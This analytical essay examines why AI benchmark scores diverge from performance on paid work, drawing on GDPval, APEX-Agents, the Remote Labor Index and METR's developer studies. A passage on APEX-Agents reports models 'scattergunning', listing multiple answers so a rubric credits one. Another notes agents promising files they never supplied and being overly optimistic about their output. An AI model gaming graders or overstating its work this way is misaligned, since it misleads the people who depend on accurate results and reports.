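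How well contest scores predict performance at work also depends on why scores on different tasks correlate, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it makes the model better at everything, and we can infer ability at office work from olympiad results. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. A contest score then predicts performance at work only as long as developers put comparable effort into work tasks.

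Epoch AI found slight evidence for the second world. After removing the general component, it found a weaker pattern that separated benchmarks for computer use and simulated office work from those for advanced mathematics and vision. Anthropic's Claude models tended to be relatively strong on the first group, and GPT-5 on the second. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question in August 2026.

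These correlations are also between benchmarks, most of which have clear instructions and an answer key. When people have judged the work instead, their judgments have sometimes differed widely from benchmark scores. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests, and human judges accepted fewer than one in ten of the Remote Labor Index projects that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 attempted.

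### Why a correlation doesn't fix the level

The figures can be this low even when the correlation is very high. A correlation measures whether models that do better on one test also do better on another, not how well any of them does on the second.

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index makes this easy to see. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, it places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI then draws an S-shaped curve for each benchmark to convert capability into an expected score:

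score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and *a* determines how steeply scores rise around that point. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The following figures are invented. The contest has *D* = 135 and *a* = 0.2. Both kinds of work have *a* = 0.1, with *D* = 145 for the easier kind and *D* = 165 for the harder.

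| Model's capability | Contest | Easier work | Harder work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 18% | 3% |
| 140 | 73% | 38% | 8% |
| 150 | 95% | 62% | 18% |

All three columns rank the models identically, so every rank correlation is 1. Yet a model that scores 95% on the contest scores 62% on one kind of work and 18% on the other. Someone who knew only the contest scores and the correlations couldn't tell which kind of work was involved.

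The same is true of people in principle, but employers have long experience of people. Nearly every olympiad medallist can remember last week's meeting, notice that a request makes no sense and ask a colleague about it, so an employer can take these abilities for granted and treat the medal as evidence of additional ability. An employer can't assume that a model has them. The agents that Trinh and colleagues tested, for example, often didn't ask for information they needed.

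Estimating the missing numbers, *D* and *a*, requires testing models on the work itself. In principle, results from two models of different capability would be enough to estimate both, and the curve would then forecast how well a third would do. The forecast would be too high if the developer had trained the third model heavily on contest problems and hardly at all on the work, because that training would have raised its contest results, and therefore its estimated capability, without improving its performance on the work to match.

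## How AI scores on tasks taken from paid work

GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all test models on something close to paid work, so they can provide some of the numbers that contest scores don't. They also help to check how much the four properties explain. If models do badly at paid work mainly because clients are vague, leave out context or ask for the impossible, they should do well on benchmarks without those difficulties. All three benchmarks exclude most of them, yet GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.25% on the Remote Labor Index.

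### What the tasks involve

Brand and Burnham give examples from each benchmark. In one GDPval task, the solver acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares an Excel quote, using a price list and World Health Organization standards that the solver looks up online. In an APEX-Agents task, the solver works out what shareholders' payouts would be worth today if a company became a real estate investment trust. One Remote Labor Index project is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds from photographs, plus five animations showing their features. The freelancer who did that job reported spending 60 hours on it.

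| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them, modelled on their own past work | Professionals wrote them for simulated projects | Real freelance projects |
| Mean human time | About 7 hours | About 2 hours | About 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
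| Judge | Experts, who compare the AI's work with a professional's | A language model with a rubric | Trained evaluators, who compare the AI's work with a professional's |
| Well specified | Nearly always | Not always at first; yes after a revision in September 2026 | Mostly, though not on how polished the work must be |
| Self-contained | Yes, with some web research | Yes, but the solver has to find the right files | Yes |
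| Answer key | No | Yes | No |
| Guaranteed solvable | Yes | Yes, in effect | Yes, since a professional has done every project |

The APEX-Agents tasks take place in 33 simulated workplaces, which contain an average of more than 160 files each, according to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*. Scores were low at launch partly because Mercor (2026) deliberately looked for cases where current models were unreliable. To find them, it surveyed hundreds of professionals about how they spend their time and used tasks that they wished an AI agent could help with.

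The tasks differ less in value than in the human time they take. Brand and Burnham point out that clients paid an average of about $600 for the Remote Labor Index projects, and that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more.

### Scores since September 2025

The table shows the best score on each benchmark at various dates.

| Date | GDPval, wins or ties | APEX-Agents, passed in one attempt | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
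|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | – | 2.5% (Manus) |
| January 2026 | – | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | – |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| April 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | – | – |
| July 2026 | – | – | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| September 2026 | – | 68.6% (Claude Fable 5.1), revised tasks | – |
| October 2026 | – | 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon), revised tasks | – |

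The percentages in different columns measure different things. GDPval counts wins and ties against a professional's work. A model as good as the professionals would win about as often as it lost, so with ties included it should score a little over 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 was close to that level and GPT-5.5 is well past it. The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index also counts wins and ties against a professional, but evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. To pass an APEX-Agents task, a model has to meet every criterion in the rubric.

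OpenAI designed GDPval and also sells the models that score highest on it, which is a reason for some caution, although the company ranked a competitor's model first when it launched the benchmark. The judging also wasn't perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files, but experts might have recognised Claude from its use of the first person or GPT models from their dashes, and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work. Differences of two or three points probably mean little. For example, in OpenAI's April 2026 figures, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly less than GPT-5.5, even though Pro is more expensive and meant to be more accurate.

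Claude Fable 5 has two published scores on the Remote Labor Index. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1%, while Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists 15.8%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 16.1% score covers only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. That score corresponds to 35 accepted projects, which would be 14.6% of the full set if every missing project had failed. The 15.8% score would fit 38 accepted projects out of 240.

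### Hedged answers and unread email on APEX-Agents

APEX-Agents scores rose the most, but part of that rise comes from changes to the test. In early July 2026, Mercor's researchers noticed that models were giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, which Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. The rubrics checked only whether the right information appeared. A model could therefore calculate a company's value once with a median and once with a mean, present both, and pass if either was correct, whereas a banker would normally have to choose one.

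The revised benchmark has 240 tasks, half as many as the original. Its judge gives no credit for a criterion if the model hedges, and domain experts checked that each task has a single correct answer. The tasks are better specified than before because the researchers put the information needed to reach that answer in the simulated company's emails, spreadsheets and documents, but the model still has to search for it.

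Bennett and colleagues report that the better specifications raised scores overall, so the increase from 30% to 68.6% reflects both better models and a different test. Nobody has published how much each contributed. The later increase is easier to interpret because Mercor's *APEX newsletter* gives the same 68.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 as the revised leaderboard did. It gives 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, and the margins of error, about five points and four points, are too small to account for the difference.

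Some models lost marks because they didn't look for missing details, even though they were told in the instructions that useful context might be in the files, including messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in only about 15%. Searching helped both of them considerably, and Kimi K3 gained the most of any model, a 29.7% task-level improvement. This resembles Trinh and colleagues' finding that agents often neglect a tool for asking questions, though here the models could get the details without anyone having to answer. Employers therefore can't assume that a model with access to company email will read it.

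The benchmark also shows how consistent models are. GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the tasks in all four of its runs, the highest share for any model. Its success rate on a single attempt was no higher than Claude Fable 5.1's 68.6%. Even if every attempt had an independent 68.6% chance of success, it would have solved only about 22% of the tasks in all four runs. It must therefore succeed reliably on many tasks and fail repeatedly on others. For an employer, this makes retrying a failed task less useful but the model more dependable on tasks it has already done well.

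Scores also varied by profession. On the original tasks, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists top scores of 67.9% in law, 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in investment banking. Each score is the average share of rubric criteria a model met, which gives credit for partly correct work, so the scores aren't comparable with the pass rates in the table.

### Why freelance projects failed at launch

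Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that evaluators had described in about 400 evaluations of AI work on the Remote Labor Index.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video lasting 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, or files in the wrong format |
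| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

A deliverable could have more than one fault, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Between 36% and 53% of deliverables were incomplete or had unusable files, depending on how much the categories overlap. A freelancer would notice most such faults by opening the files before sending them. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the product or trying it out.

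GDPval provides evidence of the same weakness. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost to professionals because they didn't fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file and didn't supply it. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs had stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors.

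When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its documents, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, but 64% of the PowerPoint files still had glaring errors. The model could therefore have checked its work without being told to but usually didn't, and even when it checked, it missed or failed to fix many errors.

The few successes on the Remote Labor Index at launch were mostly creative projects involving sound or images. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and produced logos and advertisements that evaluators judged as good as a human professional's. They also did well at writing reports and programming interactive charts.

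The launch scores depend on too few successes to rank the agents. Manus, an agent from the company Butterfly Effect, led with 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%, or two projects. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables and judge which came closer to satisfying the client. Newer models generally did better in these comparisons, so models were already improving before the automation rate reflected it.

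The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The judgements may still be right, since an empty file is easy to reject. But the agreement rate gives little evidence about how well evaluators agree on borderline work, which is becoming more common as models improve.

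### A better set-up for the agents

By July 2026, the models and the conditions in which they worked had improved. A model's scaffold is the software around it, which determines which programs it can use and how long it can keep working. The table compares the original conditions with those the Center for AI Safety described in July.

| | At launch, October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | A research scaffold, or the company's own for Manus | Claude Code or Codex, with a tool for using the mouse and seeing the screen |
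| Software | Little relevant software installed | More than 30 professional applications |
| Time limit | One hour | 24 hours |
| Budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 |
| Review before submission | Left to the agent | A separate critic agent, with revisions until it is satisfied or the money runs out |

Brand and Burnham thought the first evaluations probably understated what models could do. One scaffold ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable alternatives. Another steered agents towards particular generators for images, speech and video. An agent that relied on the video generator Veo 3 produced work with that generator's faults, such as garbled text. The one-hour limit was also very short for projects that took people 29 hours on average.

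At launch, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects with a scaffold that had it type commands and 0.8% with one that had it use the mouse and screen. This is a difference of four projects against two, so it could easily be chance.

The developers told Brand and Burnham that they had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still automated only 3.75% of projects. The Center for AI Safety considers the critic, which was added later, especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, but it hasn't published scores with and without the critic.

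The best evidence that the models themselves improved is that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in the same kind of scaffold. Claude Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens also cost more, and the researchers raised the limit so that most projects could finish. To separate the effect of better models from that of the changed set-up, someone would have to run one of the 2025 models in the 2026 set-up. Without that test, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% measures progress in complete AI systems, which are what a client would use, and is a less certain guide to progress in the models alone.

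The larger budgets also affect whether automation would save money. If Claude Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950, while professionals charged $633 on average. The real cost must be lower, because most attempts finished within the limit and a client would try the model mainly on projects where it was likely to succeed. But the $950 excludes the cost of checking the work, and a client would need to reject about five failed attempts for every success.

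Most of the work is still not good enough. The Center for AI Safety shows as examples an engagement ring that a client wanted redesigned around a stone of a different shape, an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and a bathroom redesign. It judges that none of Claude Fable 5's versions would be acceptable as finished work. The ring was much better than the earlier models' versions, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional.

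Scaffolds matter on the other benchmarks too. The original APEX-Agents scaffold gave models 79 tools, many of which repackaged common Python libraries that models could already use. Brand and Burnham suspected that a plain coding scaffold would work better. For the revised version, Bennett and colleagues searched 26,302 runs for software packages that models had tried to use, and installed the ones that appeared often.

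### What these results rule out

Manus failed on 97.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Vague goals can't explain most of the failures on the index, because the researchers had filled in whatever the briefs lacked. The projects were also possible, since someone had already completed each one.

The strongest objection is that a brief can't spell out everything a professional would take for granted. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for individual projects and found that work could meet the criteria but still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. Unstated expectations may therefore explain some of the poor-quality work, but they hardly explain empty files or a video that was nearly eight minutes too short.

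The lack of an answer key doesn't directly explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index either, because people judge the work on both. Without an answer key, GPT-5.5 did very well when the product was mostly text, spreadsheets or slides, and badly when it was mostly visual. A stricter standard on the Remote Labor Index is also unlikely to explain the gap, since its evaluators ask whether a client would accept the work, while on GDPval a usable document still loses if the expert prefers the human's.

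Answer keys could still matter indirectly, through training. If developers concentrate on work that a program can check, models may improve more slowly at visual work, as Wei's verifier's law predicts. The results fit this only partly. Programming went well, as expected, but so did logos and sound effects, which no program can grade for taste. The quality of the image and audio generators available to the agents probably explains those two successes better. Floor plans went badly, although a program could check at least some of the dimensions against the client's measurements.

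More of these failures therefore come from weak visual ability, clumsy use of professional software and poor self-checking than from vague instructions. Better scaffolds reduce some of these weaknesses, and better models may reduce all of them. But these were cleaned-up projects, and the experiments with missing requirements suggest that AI would fail more often on clients' original requests.

### Longer tasks aren't always harder

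On GDPval, models did best on tasks that took people less than two hours, and their win rate declined steadily as tasks got longer. METR's time horizon depends on the same pattern.

The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. Some tasks that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game in real time, can be beyond current models. Yet these models can finish some programming and digital art tasks in minutes that would take a person hours.

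The two results are compatible, because the Remote Labor Index mixes very different kinds of work. Suppose a model completes 30% of short programming projects, 20% of long ones and no music transcriptions. If programming makes up a third of the short projects and two-thirds of the long ones, and the rest are transcriptions, the model completes 10% of all short projects and about 13% of all long ones, even though it does worse on longer programming projects. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, so length is probably a better guide to difficulty there. The Remote Labor Index results also rest on only 15 successes for GPT-5.5 and 20 for Claude Opus 4.8, so a moderate decline in completion rate with length could go undetected.

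A time horizon measured on software is a limited guide to how a model will do on other paid work. The median Remote Labor Index project took a person 11.5 hours. If a project's subject matters more than its length, a model with an 11.5-hour time horizon on software can't be expected to complete about half of such projects. A model that can complete a day-long software task may still be unable to do a 20-minute transcription.

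### High scores on GDPval and the jobs they come from

Unlike on the Remote Labor Index, models do well on GDPval. They now match or beat professionals on about 85% of its tasks, but nobody has automated close to that share of the work in the 44 occupations it covers, which include social workers, concierges and police supervisors. For example, a model may write a better report than a police supervisor does, but a person still has to supervise the officers.

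In February 2026, Brand and Burnham considered what it would mean if models saturated the three benchmarks, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. They expected progress on the benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. Models that saturated them would speed up parts of many jobs, as coding agents have done for programmers, and people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking. Saturation wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs, because the benchmark tasks are self-contained and the solver gets a single prompt, with no discussion of the goal or feedback along the way. They expected the Remote Labor Index to take the longest to saturate, which still looks right.

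Their verdict fits GDPval better than it fits the Remote Labor Index. An office task is one piece of an employee's job, so an employer who automates it still needs the employee for the rest, but a freelance project is often everything the client wants to buy. If an AI system could reliably deliver finished work from a clear brief, a client who could write one might not hire a freelancer. Some freelance work would remain, including jobs that depend on conversations with the client. Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that a system with a perfect score on the index might still do worse than people on the kinds of work they excluded. Still, a score near 100% on the Remote Labor Index would be much stronger evidence that AI could replace workers than the same score on GDPval.

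The effect on freelancers is harder to predict at 15.8%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. This is consistent with Brand and Burnham's expectation that AI would change jobs more than replace them. But those budgets come only from clients who are still hiring, so they don't show how many others have stopped posting jobs that a model can now do.

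## How much of AI's limited economic effect the difference explains

Freelance platforms show AI's economic effect in one small market. Across the whole economy, some measures of that effect rose steeply in 2026 and others hardly moved. We therefore have to say which effect we mean before asking why it is limited.

### Rising revenue and flat earnings

AI companies' sales are growing very fast. OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. A source told Reuters the same month that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion.

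Software output has grown too. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) counted commits (saved sets of code changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub. By early 2026, more than 5% of all public commits carried the signature of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. From about the start of 2025, merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted) and new projects rose well above their earlier trends.

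Other measures look much less dramatic. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

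These figures don't contradict each other. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, and a firm can pay for a year before it gains anything. McKinsey's 37% is a share of firms and doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would stay the same if every firm that already benefited doubled its gain. GPT-5.5's high score on GDPval dates from April 2026, and few companies could have reorganised an office around the model by the summer.

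Many people now use AI and pay for it. The puzzle is why heavy users, who often report working several times faster, don't seem to finish several times as much valuable work. A related question is why models that match professionals on GDPval's tasks have taken over so few of the jobs those tasks come from. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* raised that question in February 2026, when GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts but the economic effects still looked muted.

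### Three explanations

In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI had beaten champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on university and bar exams, but the world hadn't changed much, "at least judged by economics and GDP". He called this the "utility problem" and thought the root cause might simply be that researchers evaluate AI under conditions unlike those in which people use it.

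His first example was that benchmarks normally run without people. The agent gets a task, works alone and receives a score, but someone contacting customer service doesn't send one enormous message and wait ten minutes for a complete answer. His second was that benchmarks treat tasks as independent. An engineer at Google gets better at fixing faults in the company's code as she becomes familiar with it, while an agent that attempts 500 issues in a benchmark starts afresh on each one.

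Poor measurement can't by itself make a model less useful, so Yao's argument also depends on researchers developing what improves benchmark scores. He says that methods for long-term memory exist, but that academic researchers lack benchmarks that would show why they matter. Poor measurement therefore leads to less useful models, much as researchers who train models with answer keys neglect whatever the keys leave out.

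Epoch AI has found some support for his second example. It has models play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience. The models play fairly well from the start, but Epoch AI has so far found little or no improvement from one game to the next. Employers would expect a person to learn more than that in the first months of a job.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on diffusion, the spread of a technology through organisations that have to change how they work to use it. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and diffusion as separate processes. They cite electric power as one precedent. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines. On this view,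 even if a benchmark reproduced paid work perfectly, high scores on it would come years before the corresponding economic effects.

A third group expects the gap to close as models improve. A careful example is an Epoch AI article whose writer tried AI on three tasks from his own job and forecast when it would do each well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Even chance of success by |
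|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters | It worked, but many predictions were wrong and features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that he would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | It moved the main text to one site and invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

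The writer says his forecast for the article is based on "vibes", so the dates show only what one well-informed person expected. He also doesn't expect to be out of work by 2029. Even if a model learns to prepare good podcast questions, for example, he will still have to ask the right follow-up question during the recording.

The three positions differ most clearly over what would happen if models stopped improving. The economic effect would keep growing for many years as firms caught up if diffusion is the main obstacle, but it would level off fairly soon if the main obstacle is the models' own weaknesses. Yao's position falls between these, because companies could build better tools for conversation and memory around existing models, but he expects some problems to need new methods.

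### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 is the best-known test of AI in real work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 issues from projects they already worked on. For each issue, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they didn't have to use AI at all.

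| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by experts in economics and machine learning | Roughly 40% less |
| Developers' forecast | About 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | About 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. Becker (2025), one of the researchers, says in the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* that he first suspected a mistake, because an optional tool shouldn't slow anyone down. The researchers then watched many hours of screen recordings and found several likely contributors to the slowdown, including developers' excessive confidence in AI, the need to check and correct its work, and the size of the projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code.

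Another factor was knowledge that the developers had and the model lacked. On average, they had worked on their projects for about five years and ranked about third among the contributors. Someone that familiar with the code may know the answer as soon as they read the issue, and explaining it to a model can take longer than typing it.

Experience with a project helps explain how a model can do well on METR's benchmark tasks and still slow down the developers in the trial. For the benchmark, METR times skilled people who are new to the task, like an engineer in the first week of a job. The tasks are self-contained, so five years of experience with a particular project wouldn't help. In the trial, that experience made the developers much faster without AI, which made it much harder for AI to help them.

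Becker also points out that parts of a job depend on each other. Suppose a model can write the evening-class company's refund calculation faster than the programmer can, but can't handle the later switch from cash to credit. The programmer then has to study the model's code before changing it. Writing both parts by hand may be quicker, even though the model is faster at the first.

The trial rules out the price of the tools and slow adoption as explanations for the 19% increase in time, because METR bought the developers' subscriptions and everyone had access. Missing context, unreliability and overconfidence all contributed, but the recordings don't show how much each added.

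### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

The models in that trial are long out of date. In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that this time AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten developers from the original trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

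METR thinks even these estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were increasingly missing from the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it.

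Holding back a single task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with it and 20 without. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the first nine, the experiment will show no benefit from AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some of the people it lost. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the experiment is very weak evidence of how much more.

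Since developers were avoiding experiments, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 for their own estimates. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

AI can make people much faster at their tasks without making them produce much more value, because they use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may have a model build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week to write by hand. Without AI, the researcher would never have built the dashboard, because it wasn't worth a week, so the model didn't save a week of work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) similarly treats the speedup on tasks as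 a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity. It estimates that seven of METR's technical staff completed the tasks they gave to Claude Code roughly 1.5 to 13 times faster.

Even the lower survey figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had judged their speed in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

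### More code, fewer extra releases

Demirer and colleagues studied the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers rather than relying on people's impressions. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier, because many people in a current comparison group would be using AI without leaving any public trace.

The study covers autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that complete an assigned task alone. The table shows the increases about five to seven months after adoption.

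| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 1.3 times |

The first row overstates the gain because agents write longer code than people do. But code length affects commits and releases less, and the gain still shrinks from 180% for commits to 30% for releases.

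Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and they may have done so just as they were getting busy. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on people who subscribed to a GitHub plan with no AI features. Their activity jumped too, but the increase soon faded, while the increase for people who adopted coding agents lasted. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, kept a gain of about 23%. Even if all of that gain came from being busy, it would explain only a small part of the 109% gain for interactive agents.

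Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. The model fits the autocomplete figures best with an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output.

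The standard formula for such a process shows what these numbers imply. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor of *A* while human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For files, the next stage, the formula gives an increase of 1.55 times, and the measured increase was 1.51 times. Applying the formula again to 1.55 gives 1.30 for commits, compared with a measured 1.36. Three more rounds give 1.09 for releases, compared with a measured 1.10.

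If *A* were infinite, so that writing code took no effort, releases would still rise by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, the agents must be helping with more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion and expect the difference between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on later stages. But they call the model highly stylised, and counting releases can understate output, since a team that puts twice as many improvements into each monthly release still makes one release a month.

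The study also looked at whether people used the extra software. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be worse, or people may have limited attention for new apps, in which case a perfect programmer would face the same limit. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use.

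### Half a job done ten times faster

The same arithmetic applies to a single person's job. If AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *k*).

Suppose AI does half of a 40-hour week's work ten times faster. Those 20 hours become two, the other 20 remain, and the week's work takes 22 hours. The job is only about 1.8 times faster, even if the model never makes a mistake and nobody has to check its work.

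| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI does its share of a job at ten times human speed, making it even faster adds little unless that share is already large. Extending AI to more of the job helps much more, especially when it already does most of it. At ten times human speed, raising AI's share from 20% to 50% increases the speedup of the whole job from 1.2 to 1.8 times, while raising it from 80% to 95% increases the speedup from 3.6 to 6.9 times. This is one reason a modest effect today doesn't rule out a large one later.

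OpenAI's research department is a good place to look for this pattern because its staff have the strongest models and use them heavily. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up in proportion to the coding figures.

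The difference between benchmark tasks and paid work often determines which steps of a job remain unautomated, so the two are not completely separate causes of AI's limited economic effect. In the evening-class job, a model could write the refund calculation quickly once somebody had settled the rules, but settling them and deciding whether the result was good enough would still take people's time. Those steps are hard to automate largely because they have no complete statement or answer key.

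Other steps stay with people for reasons unrelated to the task. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer also blames workflows designed before AI, and the article suggests that firms could use AI to cut the red tape around approvals. If a release has to wait a week for a signature, better code won't shorten the wait.

### Help that a benchmark doesn't allow

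Benchmark scores can also understate how useful a model is, because the model usually has to finish the task alone. At work, a person can log in to a website that has blocked the agent, point out the right spreadsheet or ask for a second version.

OpenAI reports that over six months, someone intervened at least once in more than half of its researchers' successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents are therefore far from independent, but they can still save hours of work, because an intervention may take only a few minutes.

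Suppose an agent can finish 30 of 100 six-hour tasks alone and another 35 if someone spends ten minutes correcting it on each. It would score 30% on a benchmark that doesn't allow interventions, but a user who helped would get 65 finished tasks. The extra 35 would save 210 hours of work for about six hours of help, not counting time spent checking the results. OpenAI hasn't published how long its interventions took, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, so its actual saving could be quite different.

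People also choose which tasks to delegate. An automation rate of 16% on the Remote Labor Index would be very poor for someone who had to delegate every project, but a client who has learned that a model is good at sound effects and bad at floor plans can use it only for sound effects. The developers in METR's follow-up evidently chose tasks this way, which spoiled the experiment.

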